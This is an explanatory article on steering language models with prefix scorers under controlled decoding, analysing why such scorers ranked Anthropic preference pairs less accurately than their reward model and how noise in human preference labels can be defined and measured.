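# Noisy preference labels and value learning: why prefix scorers can be weak classifiers

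## From human comparisons to scores for unfinished responses

A language model writes a response one small piece at a time, and developers often want to steer it towards responses people prefer. One way is to retrain the model. Another is to leave it unchanged and add a second model, called a prefix scorer, which reads the prefix (the prompt and the response so far) and predicts how good the finished response will be. That prediction then influences what the language model writes next.

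Building a prefix scorer takes three steps. People compare finished responses, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score finished responses, and the prefix scorer learns from the reward model to score unfinished ones. Errors at any step can affect the prefix scorer, so its poor performance alone isn't enough to identify where the problem began. The prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" can illustrate all three steps.

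### Comparing two responses

The prompt comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models with human judgements. Lambert gave it to two chatbots and got back poems with the same title. One rhymes steadily, and its goldfish expects new joys every day. The other is looser and plays on the saying that a goldfish remembers only three seconds, so each lap of the bowl feels fresh. An annotator can't look up which poem is better, as they could a president's name, but they can still pick one. The record of that pick is a preference label.

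The labels behind the main experiment on prefix scorers came from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how they were collected. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred the chosen response, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the pairs with the weakest preference. The remaining pairs included no ties and all had equal weight, so a worker who found the rhyming poem somewhat better and a worker who found it far better would produce the same label.

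To get from such records to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a hidden strength and sets the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the rhyming poem scores 1.5 and the looser one 0.5. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that an annotator will pick the rhyming poem. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference. Even if both scores are exactly right, the formula implies that about 27 in 100 annotators will choose the looser poem.

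The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. For each labelled pair, the training procedure computes both scores and adjusts the network to reduce the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the rhyming poem and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores is also about 2.7 times as large in magnitude for the second label, which contradicts the scores.

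Bai and colleagues tested whether such scores match the formula's predictions. They grouped pairs of responses by score difference and compared the share the model ranked correctly in each group with the share the formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness labels matched the predictions closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. The formula can therefore convert a score difference into an approximate probability of human preference, at least for responses that resemble the training data.

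### A reward that arrives only at the end

A language model writes a response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Sampling turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them, so likelier tokens are chosen more often but not always. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a marker that ends the response.

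Suppose the goldfish poem so far reads "Round the bowl he swims, and every lap feels", and the candidate continuations are "endless", "new" and "like". The reward model can't directly help choose between them, because it learned to score whole poems from annotators' comparisons of whole poems. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward as zero at every token except the end marker, where it equals the reward model's score for the complete response.

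One could run the reward model on the half-written poem anyway. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, criticise earlier decoding methods for doing much the same, borrowing classifiers that had never learned to evaluate incomplete text. Half a poem may look bad simply because it stops in mid-line. What the decoder needs is a forecast of how the poem will turn out, and the standard name for the quantity to forecast is the value:

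V(prefix) = the expected final reward when the base model continues from the prefix.

The base model is the language model that does the writing, left unchanged. To estimate the value of "…every lap feels new", one could let the base model finish the poem four times, score each result, and average the rewards. Rewards of 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4 would give an estimate of 1.2. Each sampled continuation is called a rollout. Four rollouts give a rough estimate and more would improve it, but running them for every candidate token at every step would take far too much computation. The prefix scorer instead learns to predict the average directly from the text.

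Under this definition, a value depends on the base model that finishes the response. A line ending in a word that is hard to rhyme has a lower value under a base model that rhymes badly than under one that rhymes well, even though the text is identical.

The value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's probability for each added token. Once the response is complete, its value is its reward. A perfect prefix scorer would therefore rank two finished poems exactly as its reward model does. But on held-out human comparisons, the scorers that Mudgal and colleagues trained picked the preferred response about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

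### The decoding rule

Controlled decoding uses values to change the odds of the next token. The new probability is proportional to

(base probability of the token) × exp(λ × V(prefix with that token added)),

where λ is a number, zero or larger, that the developer sets. The table works this out for the three candidates, with invented probabilities and values, and on the pretence that the vocabulary contains nothing else. "Endless" leads towards a gloomy poem and has a low value. "New" suits the request. "Like" leaves matters open, and its value is close to that of the prefix itself.

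| Next token | Base probability | Value | Base × exp(V) | New probability, λ = 1 | New probability, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| endless | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.611 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| new | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| like | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The products for λ = 1 add up to 2.009, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. "New" is now more likely than "endless", while the probability of "like" hardly changes. Setting λ = 0 would give the base probabilities, and a very large λ would put nearly all the probability on "new". As in the Bradley-Terry formula, a constant added to every value cancels out, so overrating all three tokens by the same amount has no effect. But a scorer that swaps the values of "new" and "endless" would make "endless" more likely relative to "new", when it should do the opposite.

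Mudgal and colleagues derive the exponential form by trading off a higher expected reward against staying close to the base model, since a model that drifts too far tends to lose its other abilities. They measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Their objective is λ times the gain in expected value, minus the divergence, and they prove that only the rule above maximizes it.

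In the goldfish example, the value of the prefix is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.60. The new probabilities for λ = 1 raise the expected value to about 0.80, a gain of 0.20. Subtracting the divergence of about 0.10 leaves a net gain of about 0.10. Always writing "new" would triple the gain to 0.60, but the divergence would be 1.20. The net result would be −0.60, which is worse than leaving the base model unchanged.

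This guarantee applies to the true values. In practice the developer uses the prefix scorer's estimates instead, so the quality of the result depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### Tokenwise control, blockwise control and best-of-K

Tokenwise control applies the rule at every token. A sixty-token poem takes sixty adjustments, each of which relies on the scorer to distinguish prefixes that differ in one token.

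Blockwise control makes fewer, larger choices. The base model writes K alternative blocks of, say, fifteen tokens each. The prefix scorer rates the text up to the end of each block, and the decoder keeps the block with the highest rating and repeats the process from there. With blocks of this length, the same poem takes four choices. The base model's probabilities determine which blocks are available, and the scorer affects only which one is kept.

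Best-of-K needs no prefix scorer. The base model writes K complete poems, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Best-of-K is a natural baseline for the other two methods because it doesn't have to predict how an unfinished poem will score. Its drawback is that the user sees nothing until all K poems are complete, whereas blockwise control can show its first line after one block.

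Blockwise control can also work with a smaller K. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, which involves no human judgement, blockwise control with K = 6 produced about the same lengths as best-of-K with K = 50, at a similar divergence from the base model. A smaller K is enough because blockwise control selects again at every block. For best-of-K, the divergence is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, or 0.64 for K = 4. The limit for blockwise control is this value times the number of blocks, so a poem in four blocks can diverge from the base model by up to 2.5 with the same K. A larger divergence allows more reward if the scorer is right, but it also increases the damage a wrong scorer can do.

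### Where prefix scorers come from, and their relation to critics

Later prefix scorers follow the design of *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), which steers a language model toward text with a chosen attribute, such as formality, without retraining it. A classifier reads a prefix and predicts whether the *finished* text will have the attribute. Yang and Klein trained it on complete texts with known labels, cutting each text at every possible point and giving every prefix the label of the whole. At each step of generation, they multiplied the base model's probability for a token by the classifier's probability that the attribute would eventually hold, then rescaled. This method follows from Bayes' rule. Controlled decoding, which came later, has the same form but uses exp(λV) in place of the classifier's probability.

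One of Yang and Klein's tests shows why it helps to score a prefix by how the finished text is likely to turn out. The system had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a second line in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. Given a first line that ended in "fear", it could have written "clear" after seven syllables, too early for the rhyme. It wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth syllable. They report a success rate of 44% over 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a model they had retrained for the task and zero for the unmodified base model. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn to look ahead, but the labels came from a rule-based checker, so the test provides no evidence about how a classifier copes with contradictory human labels.

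Controlled decoding (2023) extended the idea from yes-or-no attributes to any numerical reward. Mudgal and colleagues showed that a scorer in the style of *FUDGE* approximates the value function if its training texts are rollouts of the base model, and they added a second version that learns from its own predictions at later tokens. The approach is still in use. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses a token-level value model, and *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) trains a prefix value function for a recommender system that generates a sequence identifying the item to recommend.

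Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that made training on human feedback popular, trains a close relative of the prefix scorer. While PPO updates a language model so that its responses earn more reward, it also trains a second network, the critic, to predict from each partial response how much reward is still to come. Developers usually discarded the critic after training. Liu and colleagues kept it and used it as a prefix scorer to guide a search over possible continuations while the trained model wrote. When the task was to continue a text with a given sentiment, this raised the share of successful continuations by 34 percentage points for positive sentiment and 26 for negative, compared with sampling from the same model without the critic. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it raised the win rate by 5 points. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods,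 lists reusing the critic, also called a value model, among the established ways to guide a search.

Evidence about critics is therefore relevant to prefix scorers, but it does not transfer fully. A critic predicts the results of a language model that changes throughout training, so its target changes too, whereas the base model in controlled decoding is fixed. The critic's target also usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, unlike the value in controlled decoding.

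PPO's critic and a prefix scorer also differ in how their predictions are used. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction, called a baseline, from the reward that actually followed to estimate whether a token turned out better than expected. Lambert explains that in the simplest version of this calculation, a baseline that depends only on the text so far does not change the average direction of the update, however inaccurate it is. A poor critic therefore makes learning noisier but does not necessarily bias it. A prefix scorer's errors can directly change the output, because its ranking of the candidates determines which text is selected.

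Critics have also become less common. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO, has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, which removes the need for a critic. Lambert says this change came about because a critic takes up the memory of another large network and because researchers have not settled on a good way to train a value function on top of a language model.

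## The accuracy gap in controlled decoding and the noise explanation

The figures of 63% and 71% come from a side check in the paper on controlled decoding. Mudgal and colleagues used prefix scorers to make a language model's replies more helpful and less harmful, but the results fell short of best-of-K. They then compared the scorers with the reward model on how well each could judge a response, and attributed the gap to noisy data. They reported no experiment to support this explanation, and several features of the check suggest other causes.

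### The models and the test

All the models started as copies of PaLM 2-XXS, also known as Gecko, a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family. One copy served unchanged as the base model. Mudgal and colleagues trained another as the reward model, using the Bradley-Terry loss and one pass through Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness preference labels. They kept the checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) with the highest accuracy on an evaluation set.

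The researchers trained two more copies as prefix scorers, using text from a corpus of millions of Reddit conversations combined with a prompt about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model scored the finished responses, and the scorers learned from those scores. CD-FUDGE, the scorer in the style of *FUDGE*, has an outcome target, which is the reward of the finished response. CD-Q has a bootstrapped target, which is the average of its own predictions one token later, or the reward at the end marker.

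The check used 1,500 labelled pairs from Anthropic's data. Each model scored both finished responses in every pair. A model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gave the preferred response the higher score.

| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Human labels on Anthropic's pairs | 0.804 | 0.709 |
| CD-FUDGE | Reward model's scores, outcome target | 0.632 | 0.629 |
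| CD-Q | Reward model's scores, bootstrapped target | 0.624 | 0.631 |

The "training pairs" are those the reward model trained on. The scorers trained on neither set, and their accuracy is about the same on both. The reward model's 80.4% on the training pairs partly reflects labels it had already fitted, so its 70.9% on the test pairs is a fairer comparison with the scorers.

With 1,500 pairs, some of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% margin for an accuracy p measured on n pairs is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.4 percentage points for p = 0.63 and n = 1,500. The 7.8-point gap between the reward model and CD-Q has a margin of about 3.4 points if we treat the two accuracies as independent, so the choice of test pairs can't explain it. Mudgal and colleagues don't make clear whether the 1,500 pairs are for each column or for both together. With only 750 test pairs, the margin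 on the gap would be 4.7 points, still smaller than the gap itself.

The difference between the two scorers gives no reason to prefer either training target. CD-Q leads by 0.2 points on the test pairs, or three pairs out of 1,500, and CD-FUDGE leads by twelve pairs on the training pairs. Both scorers are clearly better than guessing, at about 13 points above 50%. The margins of error account only for the choice of pairs. Retraining a scorer from a different random start might also change its accuracy, and the table has only one figure for each model.

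### Is good accuracy necessary?

Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on this task "necessary but not sufficient" for relying on a scorer in practice. It isn't sufficient because the task uses finished responses, while a scorer is mostly used on unfinished ones. A scorer could rank whole goldfish poems perfectly and still fail to predict whether "endless" or "new" leads to a better poem.

Whether it is strictly necessary is less clear. During decoding, the scorer compares continuations of the same prefix, all written by the base model, while the check compares responses that Anthropic's models wrote to Anthropic's crowdworkers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises the same problem for reward models. It defines accuracy relative to a distribution of response pairs, and warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the prompts and responses met in use are very different.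 A scorer with 63% accuracy on Anthropic's pairs could be more or less accurate on the continuations it compares during decoding, and the same scorers did noticeably improve the base model's replies under blockwise control. The 63% is still a warning sign, because a scorer that had learned the value function well, and on a wide enough range of text, would have done better.

### What the noise explanation requires

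Mudgal and colleagues write that the gap is "likely due to the noisy nature of the training data". As future work they suggest "value function learning methods better suited to noisy reward environments". In a draft from February 2024, Mudgal and colleagues had called the scorers "much weaker" than the reward model, which the final version softens to "weaker", but the explanation didn't change. For it to account for the gap, three things have to be true:

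1. The data contain a substantial amount of noise.
2. The noise lowers the accuracy of the prefix scorers more than that of the reward model.
3. Nothing else in the experiment would produce a gap of this size.

It is plausible that the training data are noisy, but "the training data" could refer to three things. It could mean the preference labels, since annotators disagree and make mistakes. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) benchmarks reward models on a cleaned version of Anthropic's test pairs, which suggests that the original pairs weren't reliable enough to use unchanged. It could also mean the reward model's scores, which may be wrong for some Reddit conversations. Or it could mean the randomness in sampling, since the base model may finish the same prefix well one time and badly the next. The phrase "noisy reward environments" fits the last two readings better than the first. Mudgal and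 colleagues don't say which they meant, and they don't measure any of the three.

It is harder to see why noise would hurt the scorers more. The reward model learned directly from the human labels and still reached 70.9%, whereas the scorers learned only from the reward model's scores. A reward model gives the same finished response the same score every time, so an annotator's mistake can reach a scorer only as a fixed error in the reward model, not as noise that varies from one query to the next. Mistakes in the test labels don't explain the gap either, because they pull both accuracies towards 50% and so make the gap look smaller than it is.

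A scorer that is less accurate than its reward model must have failed to reproduce some of what the reward model got right. The reward model's fixed errors may be harder to learn than the rest of its scoring, but a scorer that missed only those errors would be more accurate than the reward model.

Random sampling is the only source of fresh noise in the scorers' training. It affects the two scorers differently because CD-FUDGE learns from the reward of whichever response is in the data, while CD-Q's target averages over all possible next tokens. If this noise were the main problem, one might expect CD-Q to be more accurate, but the check found no difference. This is only weak evidence that sampling noise isn't the main problem, since CD-Q's target depends on predictions that may be wrong.

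The experiment wasn't designed to rule out other causes. All the accuracies come from one reward model and one scorer data set, so they don't show what would happen with cleaner labels or different conversations. A scorer's predictions may also be noisy without noisy labels, since CD-FUDGE's predictions for finished responses were still noisy when the reward was the length of the response.

### The argument from finished responses

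Most importantly, every response in the check was complete. The value of a complete response is its reward, so a perfect scorer would have given each one the same score as the reward model. It would have ranked the same pairs correctly and also reached 70.9% accuracy.

This holds however many labels were wrong, because a perfect scorer would copy the reward model's mistakes too. It also holds however hard it is to predict how a half-written response will end. Noise in the labels might explain why the reward model reached only 70.9%, but it doesn't by itself explain why the scorers were 7.8 points less accurate. That gap comes from the scorers' failure to reproduce their reward model on these responses.

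The accuracies also give an idea of how large that failure was. For CD-Q's accuracy to be 7.8 points lower, the two models must have ranked at least 117 of the 1,500 pairs differently. The true number is probably larger, since in some pairs the scorer will have been right and the reward model wrong. Suppose the scorer agrees with the reward model on a share c of the pairs, regardless of whether the reward model is right. Its accuracy is then

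0.709c + 0.291(1 − c),

which equals 0.631 when c is about 0.81. On that assumption the two models disagreed on about 19% of the pairs, or 280 of them. The table in the paper gives no agreement rate, though it would have been a more direct measurement. It requires no human labels, so wrong labels couldn't distort it, and it would show how much got lost between the reward model and the scorer.

The argument depends on whether the scored responses included the end marker, which is where the reward arrives in Mudgal and colleagues' definition. They say they applied the scorers to pairs of prompt and response, but not whether each response included that marker. Without it, even a response that looks complete is still a prefix, because the base model might go on writing.

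Leaving out the end marker could change a ranking. Suppose one poem has a reward of 1.0, and the base model would stop at its end 60% of the time. A second poem has a reward of 0.8, and the base model would stop at its end 95% of the time. If longer versions of either poem would earn 0.2 on average, the first poem's value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the second's is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. A perfect scorer would then score the second poem higher, although the reward model scores the first higher. If the test left out the end marker, some of the gap could come from cases like this rather than from weak scorers. How much would depend on how often the base model would have continued past the end of a response written by a different model.

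The reward model's own figure is a smaller source of uncertainty. Mudgal and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on an evaluation set. If the 1,500 test pairs came from that set, 70.9% is slightly too high and the gap slightly too large. Nothing in the paper suggests that accuracy on Anthropic's pairs played a part in choosing the scorers, so they had no such advantage.

### Reddit in training, Anthropic in the test

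Much of the gap more likely arose because the scorers were trained on one kind of text and tested on another. The reward model's training and test pairs both came from crowdworkers' conversations with an assistant. The scorers were trained on Reddit threads, where people mostly talk to each other and nobody has the role of an assistant. The added prompt about helpfulness and harmlessness may have narrowed the difference, but the threads still weren't requests to an assistant for advice.

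The responses differed as well as the prompts. For best performance, Mudgal and colleagues train CD-FUDGE on responses that the base model wrote. CD-Q can learn from any responses that the reward model has scored, and Mudgal and colleagues don't specify whose it learned from in this experiment. But neither the base model nor Reddit's users wrote the responses in Anthropic's data. A scorer could have learned to predict its reward model's scores for Reddit replies quite well and still have had little training on, for example, polite refusals to help with a burglary.

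The change of data could also have affected the reward scores used to train the scorers. The reward model was 70.9% accurate on Anthropic's pairs, but to train the scorers it judged responses in Reddit conversations, which were as unfamiliar to it as Anthropic's dialogues were to the scorers. Its accuracy there is unknown and could well be lower. Perhaps the most defensible reading of "noisy reward environments" is that the scorers may have learned from unreliable scores. But the cause would then be the use of the reward model on unfamiliar data, and cleaner preference labels might do little to fix that.

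A later paper, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), supports the general concern. It argues that a value function learned from the base model's typical output can't accurately evaluate text outside it, and proposes steering the model with the current value function, training that function on the resulting text, and repeating. The paper addresses the high-reward text that guided decoding tries to reach, but its reasoning also applies to a move from Reddit to Anthropic's dialogues.

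In the February 2024 draft, Mudgal and colleagues applied the CD-Q scorer to a different base model, PaLM 2-XS, without retraining the scorer, and blockwise control did about as well as best-of-K. The scorer therefore worked on text from a new model. This is limited evidence against this explanation, because the conversations still came from the Reddit corpus and the result is little evidence of how the scorer would perform on new kinds of prompts.

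The simplest test would be to train the scorers on Anthropic's prompts and repeat the check. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) came close to this. It treated one reward model as the truth and sampled artificial preference labels from it using the Bradley-Terry formula. A second reward model was trained on these labels, and then a scorer in the style of CD-FUDGE was trained on the same data set. This removes the change of data, and because the true rewards are known, one could measure exactly how much accuracy is lost at each step. However, the paper's main results concern the quality of the text the scorer helped to produce. The scorer was useful for choosing between blocks of text, but in the sentiment task it made little difference when applied to every token. Mudgal and colleagues had found much the same contrast on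 Anthropic's task, so a change of data probably isn't the only reason tokenwise control is hard.

### The other candidates

The table lists five possible causes, each with an experiment that could isolate it. Several of these causes could have contributed to the same 7.8 points.

| Possible cause | How it could lower a scorer's accuracy on finished responses | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
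| Label noise | Wrong labels mislead the reward model, and its scores become harder to learn | Flip a known share of the labels, retrain both models, and see which loses more accuracy |
| Reward-model error | The reward model misjudges the Reddit responses that the scorer learns from | Keep the conversations the same and use a stronger reward model |
| Uncertainty about continuations | Prefixes receive rewards that depend partly on luck, which makes the scorer less precise everywhere | Train on the average reward of many rollouts from each prefix |
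| Training target | The loss gives the scorer little incentive to rank finished responses correctly | Add a loss for ranking pairs and leave the data unchanged |
| Change of data | The test contains prompts and responses unlike those in training | Train the scorer on Anthropic's prompts |

Uncertainty about how a text will continue makes unfinished text hard to score. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut the responses in Anthropic's data short and gave them to ordinary reward models. The models scored the preferred response higher in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and in 60% after 50. These figures are low both because the text was incomplete and because the models hadn't trained on incomplete text. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) compares partial with full responses on the same data and finds that accuracy stays closest to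 the full-response level when the cut points are chosen using the base model's uncertainty about what comes next.

The scorers' 63% accuracy on complete responses is only slightly higher than the 60% that Xie and colleagues found after 50 tokens, although the two studies used different models. But uncertainty about continuations can't have affected the check itself, because the responses were already complete. It could have affected accuracy only through training, by making the scorers' targets less consistent.

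The training target deserves more attention than Mudgal and colleagues give it, because the scorers' loss differs from the reward model's. The reward model learns by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which is what the check measures. The scorers learn to minimize the squared error of a predicted reward, and much of that error may be unrelated to ranking. Suppose that average rewards vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, while rewards for responses to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A scorer that ignored the response and predicted each prompt's average reward would explain 94% of the variance, but would do no better than chance at choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

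The loss also sums errors over every prefix of a response. A sixty-token response contributes sixty terms, and only the last is about the finished text. The last few prefixes have values similar to that of the finished text, so in practice somewhat more of the training is relevant, but most of it still goes towards scoring responses that are far from complete. The scorers were copies of the same small model as the reward model, which only had to score whole responses.

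The form of the reward could make this worse. Mudgal and colleagues define it as the log-probability that a classifier assigns to the response being helpful and harmless. If that probability is the sigmoid of an underlying score, good responses get similar rewards. Scores of 2 and 3 become rewards of −0.13 and −0.05, while scores of −3 and −2 become −3.05 and −2.13. The order doesn't change, so the reward model's accuracy is unaffected. But a scorer that gave both responses in a pair the average of their rewards would have a squared error about 140 times smaller for the good pair than for the bad one. Training would therefore do little to teach the scorer which of two good responses is better.

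In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to the target for a different reason, which is that it averages over continuations. In their example, one prefix leads with equal probability to a response with reward 6 or one with reward −6, while another always leads to a response with reward 4. Controlled decoding gives the first prefix a value of 0 and the second a value of 4, so it steers away from the best response. They argue that a prefix should instead get the reward of its best possible continuation. Their objection would apply even if every reward were exactly right, but it can't explain the gap in the check, because a finished response has no continuations to average over and so gets the same value under both definitions.

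*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports a problem more like the one in the check. Its authors trained a language model with two kinds of value model, only one of which could read a reference answer. Without the reference answer, results were 2.3 to 3.1 points worse in five of six categories, including mathematics and coding, and 0.4 points better in the sixth, instruction following. The authors conclude that the value model's estimates weren't very accurate, and they attribute this to losses in distillation, the step in which one model learns to imitate another's scores. This agrees with the argument from finished responses, in which the loss also occurs between the reward model and the scorer. But the diagnosis is tentative, because they inferred the inaccuracy from the final language model's performance and the two versions differed in what the value model could read.

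There is also some evidence that value functions can predict human preferences reasonably well. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a value function from a teacher model that had learned from preference labels without a separate reward model. A score based on this value function ranked labelled pairs more accurately than log-probabilities did, including length-adjusted ones. The comparison didn't include a reward model, so it doesn't show whether a value function can match one on finished responses, as in theory it should.

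## What noise in a preference label is and how much there is

Mudgal and colleagues blamed noisy data without measuring how noisy it was. Preference labels are the easiest part of the data to check, because a researcher can ask a second annotator to label the same pair and compare the two labels. In most studies, the labels match on 60% to 80% of pairs. The share of mismatches that are errors depends on why annotators disagree.

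### Why labels differ

The simplest source of noise is an annotator misreading a response or clicking on the wrong one. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's prompt, giving it 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another.

Near-ties cause mismatches even when annotators pay attention. If two responses are about equally good and annotators have to pick a winner, they could pick either one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a project to curate preference labels, reports that even trained annotators kept finding pairs they couldn't judge confidently.

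People also disagree because they want different things. A reader who likes rhyme and one who finds it childish may choose different poems about a goldfish, and each would give their own label again next week. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the disagreements in preference data into ten categories. It traces most of the disagreements to causes such as prompts that left the task unclear and differences in response style, which contradicts the common assumption that disagreement is simple noise.

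Sometimes an annotator has no settled preference and responds only because the task requires an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1960s survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In their own data, one annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three separate ratings.

Finally, annotators can share a bias. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests that annotators may wrongly favour longer summaries, and proposes comparing word counts with ratings to check. In the Anthropic data, Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers, who weren't expected to check many facts, often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

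Asking the same person again, or asking more people, helps to separate these causes:

| Cause | The same annotator labels the pair again | Many annotators label the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | The majority outvotes it |
| Near-tie | May switch | The split is close to even |
| Real disagreement | Repeats the label | The split shows the mix of views |
| No settled preference | May switch | There may be no stable majority |
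| Shared bias | Repeats the label | The majority has the bias too |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation because only systematic variation has structure that a model can learn. Shared bias is especially troublesome for this reason. A reward model can learn from its labels to favor longer responses, which then adds a systematic error to its scores.

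### A pair that splits 55 to 45

The flip rate is the probability that a label is the opposite of the one a careful judgement would give. This definition works well for slips, but it is harder to apply when careful people disagree. If 100 annotators compare the two goldfish poems and 55 choose the one that rhymes, it is unclear whether the other 45 labels are errors.

According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the answer depends on the annotators' role. They may be standing in for the developers, who lack the time to judge every pair. In that case the developers' own view decides, and if they like the looser poem, the majority is wrong. Or the labels may be evidence about a fact, such as which of two answers to a sum is correct. In that case the minority is probably wrong, but a vote this close is weak evidence. Its 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way,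 so a second panel could easily reverse it.

If the labels are instead evidence about what the public likes, the 45 are part of the finding. In Coyne's remaining possibility, a representative group of annotators has the authority to decide, as a legislature does, so the 45 would have lost a vote without making a mistake. Coyne adds that agreement between annotators is a sensible quality check only when they have a standard to converge on, and they have none when they represent the public or hold authority over the outcome.

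*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a real pair of this kind. The post is by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother. One summary covers more of the post but wrongly says that the writer doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but misses the gist. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. The researchers' instructions gave more weight to the essence of a post than to accuracy, which favors the first summary. But the instructions also warned that there were no hard rules for such trade-offs, so it would be odd to call the three votes for the second summary mistakes.

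Both readings are mathematically possible. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) define noise as departure from an ideal annotator, and they give two versions of that annotator. One always picks the item with the higher true reward, so if the rhyming poem is truly better, all 45 minority labels are flips. The other picks at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. It produces a 55–45 split when the rewards differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.20, and in that case none of the 45 labels is a flip.

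For training a reward model, the second version makes more sense. The 45 labels keep the two scores close together, and if someone "corrected" them all, the loss would push the scores further and further apart. A minority label is therefore an error only when it violates a standard that the annotators were supposed to apply. An agreement rate can't distinguish the two versions, so any flip rate calculated from it includes near-ties and real disagreement as well as mistakes.

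### Uniform noise and noise that depends on the example

The simplest model of noise gives every label the same chance of being flipped. Li and colleagues call this uniform noise and contrast it with noise that depends on the features of the pair. They study simulated robots, and the annotator compares two stretches of movement. In one of their noise models, the chance of a flip is min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two movements, so an annotator confuses similar movements more often than different ones. Another flips the labels of the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest.

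Human labels look much more like these models than like uniform noise. In the summarization study, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons (between two summaries by the same model) to about 85% for the most proficient annotators on the easiest. The Bradley-Terry formula likewise predicts more disagreement on close pairs.

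Noise that depends on the example can be harder to find than uniform noise, since a wrong label on a close pair looks much like a right one. Li and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels and tried a method built to filter out uniform noise. In most of their settings with dependent noise, methods without a filter could do better. There were exceptions, such as a walking task in which flips tied to large differences in the robot's joint forces were easier to detect than uniform ones.

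### From an agreement rate to a flip rate

Suppose two annotators label the same pair, each has flip rate e, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 73% implies a flip rate of about 0.16, and agreement of 63% implies about 0.25. The flip rate is lower than the disagreement rate because an error by either annotator alone makes the labels differ.

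The summarization study allows a rough test of the formula. Its annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 0.17. If their errors were independent, the majority of three annotators would be wrong only 7.5% of the time. If the researchers also had a flip rate of 0.17, they should have agreed with that majority on 78% of pairs. They actually agreed on 77%, compared with 72% for single labels. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which everyone was guessing, taking a majority wouldn't have raised agreement.

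This test can't detect a bias that annotators and researchers share, and the formula is least accurate when there is such a bias. Suppose that on 90% of pairs, each annotator errs 10% of the time. On the other 10%, the worse response is longer, and each annotator picks it 90% of the time. Two annotators will agree on 82% of pairs in each group, because (1 − e)² + e² is the same for e = 0.1 and e = 0.9. The formula therefore gives a flip rate of 10%, although the true average is 18%.

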